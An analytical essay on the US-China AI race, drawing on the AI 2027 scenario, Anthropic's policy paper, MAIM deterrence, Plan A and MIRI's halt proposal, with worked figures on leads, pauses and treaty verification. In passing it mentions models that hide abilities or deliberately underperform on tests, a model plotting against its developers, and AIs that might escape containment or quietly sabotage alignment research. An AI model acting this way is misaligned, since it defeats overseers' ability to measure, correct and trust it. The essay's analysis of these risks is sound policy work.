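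President Trump has talked as if AI will be decisive, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Yet his government has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which he would have little reason to allow if he were sure that AI would decide the military balance. China's leaders have given even less public sign of expecting an intelligence explosion. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited in the same paper, concludes that people linked to the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel forced to race anyway if Americans keep acting on that story.

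Two countries are more likely to race when the gap between them is small, because a country that is years behind can't win by hurrying and gives the leader little to fear. The gap was small in 2026. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published that May, estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's best, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

A race requires each side to see enough of the other's progress to be alarmed, but not enough to be reassured. In the scenario, China learns about Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 from its last spy. Even a government that got hold of a rival's model might misjudge it. Barnett and Scher point out that a developer can lock a model's best abilities behind a password, that a model may deliberately do badly on tests, and that nobody knows how to determine the upper limit of what a model can do. In 2026 anyone could download and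 test the models Chinese companies published, but unreleased models were much harder to assess.

Two governments that would both prefer to slow down may still carry on if each fears the other would continue in secret. American diplomats in the scenario consider an arms control treaty in August 2027, but their government would rather extend its lead, and China's overtures fail. Real relations were somewhat better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help after an accident, but neither side could use it to check whether the other had stopped training.

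### Theft, sabotage and Taiwan

In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence agencies think in mid-2026 that they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. They could steal Agent-1 immediately, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2.

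The theft brings DeepCent closer to OpenBrain and strengthens Washington's belief that it is in an arms race. The President's retaliatory cyberattacks mostly fail, but they show Beijing that the US is willing to sabotage China's AI, and both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan. Each government can describe its moves as a response to the other's and now has better evidence that the other won't stop.

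Taiwan matters because its chipmaker TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. Some Party members raise the idea of a blockade or an invasion as early as mid-2026, and by the following August the hawks are urging action. The doves propose trying harder to steal the weights again, perhaps by physically infiltrating a datacentre. An attack on Taiwan would threaten America's future supply of chips but wouldn't remove the ones it already has. If the intelligence explosion takes only months, those chips might decide the outcome before a shortage hurts the US, so the hawks' plan makes more sense in a slower race.

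That month, the White House also tightens its restrictions on chip exports, which makes the gap between the two countries more likely to grow. It asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese datacentres as a last resort. These preparations are meant to protect America's lead, but a Chinese leader who learned of them would have a stronger reason to act before the gap widened.

The reviewer in Inference Magazine finds the American leaders in these scenes far too casual. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee is "jubilant" at the chance to beat China. The reviewer argues that great powers want to preserve a strategic balance and that anything likely to undermine nuclear deterrence would frighten both sides. This is a fair criticism of the committee's mood, but fear would not necessarily make the outcome safer, because frightened leaders may also act rashly.

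### Two months behind in August 2027

In August 2027 DeepCent's two-month gap amounts to 20 months of ordinary algorithmic research, because its progress multiplier is 10. OpenBrain's is 25.

Suppose both multipliers stay the same. By October DeepCent reaches the point where OpenBrain was in August, but OpenBrain has meanwhile done another 50 months' worth of research. DeepCent would need five months to cover that, so the lead has grown from two months to five:

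new lead = old lead × (25 ÷ 10)

The lead grows more slowly in the story, reaching three months by November in the race ending, because DeepCent's AI is also improving and its multiplier doesn't stay at 10.

The same numbers show what happens if OpenBrain stops its research completely to work on safety.

| OpenBrain stops for | DeepCent's position when OpenBrain restarts | Time OpenBrain then needs to draw level |
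|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months of ordinary research behind | Still ahead |
| 2 months | Level | None |
| 3 months | 10 months of ordinary research ahead | 20 days |
| 6 months | 40 months of ordinary research ahead | 80 days |

Leaders treat a lead as time they can use for safety work. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is two months ahead and would lose first place if it paused for longer. Aschenbrenner made the same point in 2024 when he wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. In the scenario's October debate, opponents of slowing down think the United States could do so and stay ahead only by sabotaging DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, or getting a last-minute treaty.

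On these figures, though, OpenBrain could pause for a month longer than its lead allows and catch up within three weeks. The estimates in the last column are too optimistic for long pauses, because DeepCent's multiplier would rise as its models improved. But after a short pause, the loss of first place looks temporary. It seems unacceptable only to a leader who thinks the rival could use a few weeks' lead to do something decisive, such as disabling America's defences. So how much of the lead a president is willing to give up also depends on whether they believe AI could provide decisive military power.

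OpenBrain could also slow down without losing its lead, an option that the debate between stopping and racing leaves out. If it slowed from 25 to 10, it would match DeepCent's pace and stay two months ahead. Any speed above that only lengthens the lead. To slow down safely, American officials would need to know how fast DeepCent was moving and speed up again as it did. A government that isn't sure of its rival's pace will probably leave a wide margin for error and go faster than it needs to.

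### Spending the lead and buying it back

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses up its two-month lead replacing Agent-4 with the weaker but more transparent Safer-1, and by December DeepCent has caught up. In return, OpenBrain has a model that can't plot without being noticed and a method for building better-behaved successors.

The US company then recovers its lead by using the datacentres that the President transfers to it under the Defense Production Act. Earlier in the decade, a brilliant team could make up for having fewer chips by finding better algorithms. By late 2027, AIs do all the AI research in both countries, so the company that can run more AIs and experiments has an advantage that human talent can no longer offset.

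OpenBrain rebuilds its lead slowly. In February 2028, its research multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, so each month it gains 50 months' worth of ordinary research on DeepCent. DeepCent could do that much research in ten days, so at that rate OpenBrain would need six months to rebuild a two-month lead, although its larger stock of chips also lets it train bigger models. OpenBrain has a superintelligence by April.

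China has no such room to slow down. DeepCent's leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model is misaligned too, but any delay would put them further behind, and they have no rival companies' chips left to collect. They hope for a safety method that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and the Party picks a method that everyone in the room finds convincing. OpenBrain's safety work therefore makes only the American AI safer. OpenBrain can be cautious because it has gathered more chips, and if that larger supply pushes DeepCent to cut corners, it also makes the Chinese AI more dangerous.

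### What Anthropic's six-week delay achieves

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. The group thinks its estimate is slightly too low.

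The delay has a small effect because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods while the big training run is on hold. A run that starts in January can use six more weeks of discoveries than one that started in November, so it should produce a better model and make up much of the lost time.

A rule that interrupts the research loop has a larger effect. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland reports what the group's model predicts if such waits applied throughout the period of rapid progress.

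| Waiting period | Delay until AI automates all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty. The calculation for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The comparison still makes sense, because a model that nobody may use for research can't help build its successor, whereas researchers can keep using all the existing models if a training run is postponed.

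The estimate also doesn't measure everything that Anthropic might gain. The company wanted time to improve its safeguards, and it gets six more weeks to do that before the next large run begins. If the delay slows progress by only two or three days, it reduces Anthropic's lead over anyone else very little.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much AI development has to slow down to be safe. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland replies that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so no American company or president can make AI safe enough by using the lead alone. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with Beijing. The US would resume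 only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

### The case for a longer lead

If a lead gives a country time to make AI safe, its government could try to widen that lead. Anthropic makes the strongest case for this in its May paper, which compares two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies have time to set rules for the technology. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and China has put AI to work faster across its economy and armed forces.

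Part of the argument is that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. Anthropic also fears that AI would aid repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and powerful AI might do that work instead.

The paper also makes a safety argument like the one in *AI 2027*. When two countries are nearly tied, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would relieve that pressure. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but expects them to go better when America is far ahead.

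Its main tool for getting there is export controls on chips. The paper cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have kept up anyway, in Anthropic's account, by getting round the controls in three ways:

- They smuggle chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
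- They use chips abroad. American law restricts the sale of a chip but not remote access to it, so Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asia. The House voted 369–22 in January to close this gap, but in May the bill had still not passed the Senate.
- They copy American models by distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a huge scale, often through fraudulent accounts, and training another model on them.

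One study that the paper cites estimates that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Export controls lengthen the US lead by slowing China. Unlike a crash programme, they don't require American companies to hurry or skip tests, so in principle every month gained could go to safety. But Beijing is unlikely to see the controls as a safety measure, and they give it more reason to steal models and to worry about Taiwan. They also work slowly, since they mostly affect the chips a country will have next year.

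Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because Chinese companies compete with it and it accuses them of copying its models. That doesn't refute its argument. A bigger problem is that the argument assumes a government with a long lead would use it to be careful. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind and the General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, which supports Anthropic's claim that a lead brings bargaining power. But the President turns the offer down, because OpenBrain's leaders ask why America should stop when it is winning. In the slowdown ending, the President's AI adviser presents two options, making a deal with China or crushing it, and the President chooses the second. These decisions are fictional, but they show that a lead makes caution possible without ensuring that a government will choose it.

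Even a lead of 24 months would also be much shorter than the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

### Being overtaken, going to war, losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race exposes the United States to three dangers: it might lose, since at most one country can win; it might provoke a war; and whoever comes first might build an AI that nobody can control.

The last danger is that people who ignore safety can build powerful AI more quickly and easily. A race leaves less time for alignment research, makes cooperation on it harder and encourages secrecy, so fewer outsiders can spot mistakes. If several projects disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide the result for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr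 Wang. The paper warns that officials who think losing the race is unacceptable might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

Uncertainty about who is stronger could lead to war. Analysts can't count AI the way they count missiles and aircraft, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments in the same crisis might each expect to win. Faster automation of weapons would also leave them less time to think, and a weaker country might hand nuclear decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to launch, is a precedent.

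Belief in a decisive advantage also gives leaders a motive to strike first. Suppose Chinese leaders think that in six months American AI will be able to find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would make their nuclear deterrent worthless. Sabotage or even war now might seem less bad to them than waiting, and American leaders who expected such an attack would have a reason to act first themselves.

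The danger comes from what leaders expect, because a government that mistakenly fears being disarmed has the same motive to attack as one whose fear is justified. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. He may be right, but this would reduce the danger only if leaders believed it.

According to the review in Inference Magazine, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed after the Second World War that America threaten or even start another war before the Soviet Union could build nuclear weapons. America did neither, and deterrence has since held. The reviewer thinks Russell's plan would have caused enormous suffering and that similar stories about AI make bad outcomes more likely.

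There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would start a war over AI. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either bombing the other over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The risk would be greatest if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, because the evidence that finally convinced sceptical leaders would also show that they had little time left.

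Anthropic's longer lead, 12 to 24 months, would give American companies more time for testing, but it is less safe than it looks because it would also give Beijing more reason to fear what America might do once that time was up. Still, the argument against racing doesn't show that falling behind would be safe. If the US slowed down alone, the two countries might trade places, and Washington would then have the motive to attack.

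### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using this fear to restrain both countries. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, each country watches the other's most advanced AI projects. If one project seems about to give its owner a decisive advantage, the rival disables it with cyberattacks or, if those fail, physical strikes on datacentres. Since both governments know this would happen, neither tries to get that far ahead.

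A standoff in which countries threaten to attack each other's AI projects is attractive because it needs little cooperation. Barnett and Scher say the threat alone might keep AI progress slow, although countries might also carry out attacks. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as medium, lower than for an American national project, but they rate the danger of war as equally high in both cases.

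The main objection is that a rival may not see the threshold coming, and a threat of sabotage works only if the rival can tell in time that it should act. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably good now, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. A speed-up from software would be especially hard to see. Satellite pictures of OpenBrain's datacentres would show little of the fivefold rise in its multiplier between June and September 2027, and China loses its last spy in August, just before Agent-4 appears. Chinese intelligence would then have to recognise the threshold from outside the company, and even the White House, which received briefings, was slow to recognise it.

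Poor visibility could also lead a government to attack too early. If it knew it might not notice a rival crossing the threshold, it would be tempted to strike in response to an ambiguous sign, such as a large new datacentre, and might hit a project that was nowhere near superintelligence.

Another difficulty, Barnett and Scher explain, is that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, but open enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage them. But in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes most of its external connections after the theft of Agent-2, and China isolates its main datacentre from outside networks. By December 2027, neither side can stop the other with cyberattacks. American operations and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by only about 25%, and OpenBrain loses some speed too. That leaves the threat of bombing datacentres in a country with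 nuclear weapons, which is less credible.

Both countries could make the threat more credible by letting each other see more of their AI projects. But they could then also check whether the other had stopped, and might not need the threat. Barnett and Scher therefore ask how such a standoff could become an agreement in which each side can verify that the other is complying.

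## What a deal between the two governments would need

In *AI 2027*, every negotiation between humans about limiting AI fails. In August 2027, American diplomats wonder whether both countries could halt research if there were evidence of AIs going rogue, and how each could check that the other had stopped. The US government rejects China's overtures because it would rather extend its lead.

In November of the race ending, the General Secretary offers concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the President refuses the offer.

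The most serious talks take place in December, in the slowdown ending. DeepCent has caught up by then, and people in both capitals are frightened enough to want a treaty. The two governments promise to take the technology seriously and prevent anyone from building an unauthorised superintelligence, but agree on nothing concrete. The obstacle is verification, or checking that the other side is keeping the agreement. Countries can count each other's missile silos, but a company can install a better algorithm in an existing datacentre without any visible change. Even if both governments let inspectors count their datacentres, either could build a secret one or keep improving its algorithms. The countries reach a deal only later, after AIs have designed it.

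A successful deal would have to overcome two problems. In the first two cases, the stronger country doesn't want a deal. In December, both countries want one but can't find a way to trust it.

### When a deal is better than a race

An example with invented numbers shows when both governments would prefer a deal. Suppose the winner of a race gets everything of value in the future, the loser gets nothing, and the US has an 80% chance of winning. A race carries a 40% risk that AI takes over, which would leave both countries with nothing. A deal lowers that risk to 10%, and the two countries divide the future's value if AI doesn't take over.

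Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the US and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to China. A deal is worth 0.9 in total. The US gains from a deal if its share of that value is above 0.48 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.53. China gains if its share is above 0.12 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.13, so the US share must be below 0.87. Both governments do better with a deal than by racing if the US share is between 0.53 and 0.87.

The range depends heavily on what leaders believe. All the cases below assume that a deal carries a 10% risk of takeover.

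| What the leaders believe | Smallest share the US would accept | Largest US share China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A race carries a 40% risk | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| A race carries a 20% risk | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| A race carries a 10% risk, the same as a deal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| China puts the risk of a race at 40%, the US at 10% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Both put it at 10%, but the US thinks it would win with a probability of 0.9 and China gives itself 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

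If leaders think that racing adds no risk, the range shrinks to a single point, and neither country gains anything by agreeing. If they are also too optimistic about winning, as in the last row, no division satisfies both. With a 40% risk of takeover, the same two governments could still agree on a US share between 0.60 and 0.80. Shared fear of AI can therefore make a deal possible despite some disagreement about who is ahead.

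A president who feels sure of winning and sees no extra danger in racing already expects to get nearly everything, so China has almost nothing more to offer. This is why the General Secretary's concessions achieve nothing in November. Evidence about misalignment would do more to change that president's mind than a better offer.

Fear of cheating can block a deal even when the split falls inside the range. Suppose the countries agree on a US share of 0.7, the middle of the range in the first row, and that successful cheating leaves the victim with nothing. If both countries keep the deal, it is worth 0.63 to the US and 0.27 to China. The US would go back to racing if it thought China had more than a 24% chance of cheating successfully. China would accept a risk of up to 56%, because it would gain so little by racing. Imperfect verification can be enough, but it has to satisfy the country that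 is ahead, which gives up more by agreeing.

This illustration separates three questions that people often conflate when they argue about a treaty: how dangerous leaders think a race is, who they think would win it, and whether they could detect cheating. But real leaders don't calculate like this, and the future isn't a prize that two governments simply divide. The illustration also leaves out everyone else.

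### How Plan A begins

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommended course, depends on an agreement between the US and China. As Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten, several shocks like the one caused by Anthropic's Mythos convince the US government in the late 2020s that it has lost control of events. Its analysts keep warning that if the US slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. So the President, whom Alexander calls a "hypothetical wise statesman", proposes that the two countries regulate AI together.

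The forecasters assume in their story that America uses good judgement, but they tried to make other countries behave believably, including by cheating when they have a reason to. They think China could plausibly accept a deal, because its leaders also worry about losing control and about social disruption, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

That argument explains China's motive better than America's. In the illustration above, an equal division gives the US a share of 0.5, slightly less than the 0.53 it needs. A president who saw an 80% chance of winning would accept a tie only if a race carried a takeover risk of about 44% or more. If China also had a 10% chance of cheating successfully, that threshold would rise to about 49%. Plan A therefore needs a president who takes the danger from AI very seriously or is much less confident of winning.

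Alexander's other answer is that advanced AI would create a surplus large enough for everyone to have plenty. The illustration treats half the future as worth half as much as the whole. But a president might think that half of an enormously rich future was worth 80% as much as all of it, because most of what people want would already be affordable. An equal deal would then be worth 0.72 to the US, well above the 0.48 from racing. This is a strong reason to compromise for a leader who mainly wants prosperity and security. It would be much less persuasive to a leader who wants dominance, since two countries can't both be dominant.

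A tie would also be hard for the US to undo. If the deal collapsed after several years of equal progress, the US might have only an even chance of winning the race that followed. At a 40% risk of takeover, racing would then be worth 0.30 to each country, compared with 0.48 for the US and 0.12 for China at the start. American leaders who foresaw this would want something lasting in return for giving up their lead, such as a larger share of the world's chips.

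### Chips, inspectors and a shared ceiling

Once the two governments have agreed in principle, Plan A proceeds in steps:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China. The governments order them to sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors to check.
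2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in datacentres so large that they are hard to hide. Customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
3. They move these chips into licensed datacentres, known as whitesites, which each country opens to the other's inspectors. Monitoring equipment shows both governments what the chips are doing.
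4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it for both countries at the same time.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but only inside the monitored datacentres and below the ceiling. Other countries eventually join, with less say over the rules. In return they get access to the AIs, datacentres on their own territory and a share of the wealth.

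The ceiling on AI capability rises quickly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, the two governments hold it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. They think they can control AIs at that level inside secure datacentres, even if some are misaligned, and they use these AIs to work on alignment and other problems. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement.

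The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet. Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop and has recommended grants to organisations working on it. That delay might be acceptable in 2026, but at the multiplier of 25 that OpenBrain reaches in August 2027, one year would bring 25 years of ordinary algorithmic progress if research didn't run into its limits. Governments that waited for a crisis before funding the equipment would probably have to switch off most of their large datacentres until it was ready. Inspectors can confirm that a datacentre has no power much more easily than they can check what its chips are computing, but shutting datacentres down costs far more, so leaders would be slower to agree to it.

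The ceiling also requires both countries to measure capability the same way. Barnett and Scher's warnings about hidden abilities apply even to a model that inspectors can examine. Inspectors in a whitesite would at least see how much compute went into training and could run their own tests. But they might still disagree about whether a model was above the ceiling, and each government would have a stake in the answer.

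Uneven economic growth becomes a further difficulty if the AIs work as well as the forecasters hope. Suppose the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years the US economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's, and the US could use that wealth to overwhelm its rival without breaking any rule about chips. Plan A therefore confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. This extends the agreement from datacentres to factories and national growth, which would make it far more intrusive and leave it without a close precedent.

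### Why Plan A doesn't simply stop

Alexander gives three main reasons for the governments to raise the ceiling and finish within a decade or two, instead of responding to AI's dangers with a fifty-year freeze.

Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the war in Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. It was a political commitment rather than a Senate-approved treaty, so the next president could simply abandon it. An agreement that began in 2029 and lasted until 2040 would have to survive three presidential terms.

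As chips and algorithms improve, people could eventually train a dangerous AI on the equipment in a university laboratory. Inspectors couldn't find every such machine without very intrusive surveillance.

Plan A is meant to work even if each country expects the other to cheat as much as it can. The forecasters therefore assume that China hides as many chips as it can and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI possible. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, and they put its chance of success at under 10%.

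In the illustration, a 10% chance of successful cheating would lower the value to the US of a 70–30 deal from 0.63 to about 0.57, which is still better than racing. So if the forecasters are right, the verification is good enough. The estimate depends on how much compute China could hide, and 1.5% could refer to two very different amounts.

### What the missing 1.5% could be

Alexander applies the 98.5% figure both to all existing chips and to China's. In *AI 2027*, China has the equivalent of 3 million H100s in mid-2026, which is 12% of the world's total, so the world has about 25 million. The two readings therefore differ by about a factor of eight. These chip counts are only a rough guide, because Plan A starts later, when both countries would have more chips. *AI 2027* also gives OpenBrain's datacentre network 2.5 million H100-equivalents and a power draw of 2 gigawatts, or about 0.8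 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| If China hides 1.5% of | H100-equivalents hidden | Share of China's stock | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own chips | 45,000 | 1.5% | about 36 megawatts |
| the world's chips | 375,000 | 12.5% | about 300 megawatts |

The smaller project would use about as much electricity as a large factory and might escape notice. The larger one would need nearly a third of the output of a typical nuclear reactor. Chinese chips are less efficient, so both figures could be higher. Other countries' spies and satellites would have a good chance of finding the larger project, unless China split it into several sites and accepted slower training. The larger project would be more useful but also harder to hide, so the two readings differ less in danger than in size.

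More basically, a government can't know it has found 98.5% of the chips unless it knows how many exist. *AI 2027*'s estimate of China's compute includes 450,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled Nvidia chips from a single year, about 15% of the country's stock. Nvidia's records would list those chips under some other buyer. Most are probably in large datacentres that inspectors would visit anyway, and finding them would help correct the records. But if a few big smuggling routes stayed hidden, inspectors could account for every chip on their list and still miss more than 1.5%.

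China would have the same doubts about the US, which has far more chips. In *AI 2027*, American companies hold 70% of the world's compute in August 2027, so if the US hid 1.5% of its chips, the hidden stock would equal about a tenth of China's total compute.

Besides compute, a secret project would need talented researchers, whose absence from public work other scientists might notice, and it would have to keep them quiet for more than ten years. But it could steal ideas from the legal projects, which would keep improving. The rising ceiling partly offsets that, because the legal AIs would run on more than sixty times as many chips and could help to find the secret project or defend against it. Under a permanent freeze, the legal AIs would stop improving, so a secret project could overtake them more easily.

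### Trust and the capacity to govern

Dave Friedman, a critic of Plan A, objects that verification creates neither trust nor state capacity. His point about trust has a reasonable answer, which is that under Plan A each government keeps to the deal because it can watch the other. Arms control between Washington and Moscow also worked this way, without requiring goodwill between them.

However, inspection only reduces the need for trust. Inspectors can confirm that China's datacentres complied last month, but not that China will still comply after a change of leader or a crisis over Taiwan, and by then the US may have given up its lead. At that point, the agreement depends on each government believing that returning to a race would be worse.

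State capacity is a bigger weakness. Alexander thinks governments could easily control new chips because they already restrict who may buy them and would only have to tighten the rules. But as of 2026, those restrictions hadn't stopped smugglers from diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one cooperating company. Plan A would need similarly skilled teams at every large datacentre in two rival countries, and people to inspect chip factories and resolve disputes.

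The forecasters hope that AIs that forecast reliably will help build the political will for all this by showing voters and politicians which policies would work. That might help in the 2030s, but the governments have to negotiate the deal and hire the first inspectors before those AIs exist. Until then, a president would have to rely on ordinary officials. The president could start by training inspectors and testing equipment in American datacentres, neither of which requires China's consent.

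### Other plans in the 2028 election

In the Plan A scenario, AI becomes a major issue in the 2028 presidential election. Both candidates constantly face questions about it and "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", a line quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One rival idea, Plan S, is a shutdown, which the reader compares to the "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

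A shutdown is easier to explain to voters than a moving ceiling that two countries administer together, and a candidate could promise it without mentioning China. But if only American companies stopped, Chinese ones could overtake them, so a lasting shutdown would need much the same agreement and inspectors as Plan A.

Alexander wants people to compare Plan A with what politicians propose, such as a ban on datacentres, weaker safety rules to help America compete with China, or job retraining. None of these would give Beijing a reason to hold back. A ban on new American datacentres would slow the US without binding anyone else. Weaker rules would speed up the race, and retraining might help workers but wouldn't affect the race.

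The reader thinks the scenario omits the most likely plan, a government takeover of the AI companies. The companies are unpopular, the law offers some ways to take them over, and the candidate with the simplest solution may win. The reader also doubts that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership, because a government would have reason to negotiate only if it believed superintelligence was coming, and a government that believed that would never leave it to companies.

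The first half of that argument seems sound as a prediction about politics, but the second is too strong. Plan A gives governments control of the chips and of what companies may train on them, so it resembles the soft nationalization in *AI 2027* more than a free market. Companies would still own their models and compete, much as private firms run nuclear power plants under inspection. Public ownership might help a president carry out the deal at home. But if it came before the deal, it would frighten Beijing, as the transfer of chips to OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

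### MIRI's proposal to halt

In November 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted a stricter agreement. It would begin with the US and China and invite other countries to join. The draft mainly limits how much computation goes into training an AI, whereas Plan A limits what the AI can do.

Under the agreement, developers couldn't train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it to a monitored facility. The agreement would also prohibit research that makes AI more capable or makes training much more efficient, and would rely on inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to catch violations.

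The limits on cluster size and on training support each other. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could do a modest training run in a few weeks, but would have to combine many such clusters to build anything near the frontier. A large network of chips is easier to detect.

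A limit on computation is easier to check than a ceiling on capability. Inspectors can estimate computation from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without having to judge how capable the model is. But the same amount of computation produces a better model each year as algorithms improve. The ban on research is meant to prevent these improvements. It is the hardest part to enforce because an AI researcher can develop a valuable idea with only a notebook, whereas physicists needed reactors and enrichment plants to build a bomb. Many people would also see the ban as an attack on scientific freedom.

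The two proposals differ most on whether people can safely use very capable AI before solving alignment. Plan A puts billions of AIs as capable as human geniuses to work on the problem, relying on guards, monitoring and slow network connections to contain them. Anyone who thinks such AIs could escape or quietly sabotage the research should prefer to halt well before that point. But a halt might have to last for decades while hardware improves and governments change, which makes Alexander's worries about delay more serious.

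For the first year or two, the proposals require similar things. Both governments have to find the large clusters, send inspectors to each other's datacentres and monitor chip factories. They could begin that work before deciding whether the limits should eventually rise.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China wouldn't pause too, and that Americans would end up under the power of Chinese AI. This is the fear of cheating from the illustration. Vance didn't say what he would do if he could be confident that China would pause too.

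American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to launch a new round of talks, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would also help Washington learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for a sceptical administration to take part, but Beijing can reason the same way, so each side may say less.

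On 20 September, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The US kept its export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese side called the exchanges candid and constructive in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

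Trump didn't want to go much further. Before meeting Xi in Washington that week, he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same way (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But at the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

The summit still produced two commitments. The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, a news report that ChinaTechNews republished (2026), quotes both governments' versions. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", so the name doesn't mean the governments were discussing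 AI far beyond human ability. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text says "AI Dialogue".

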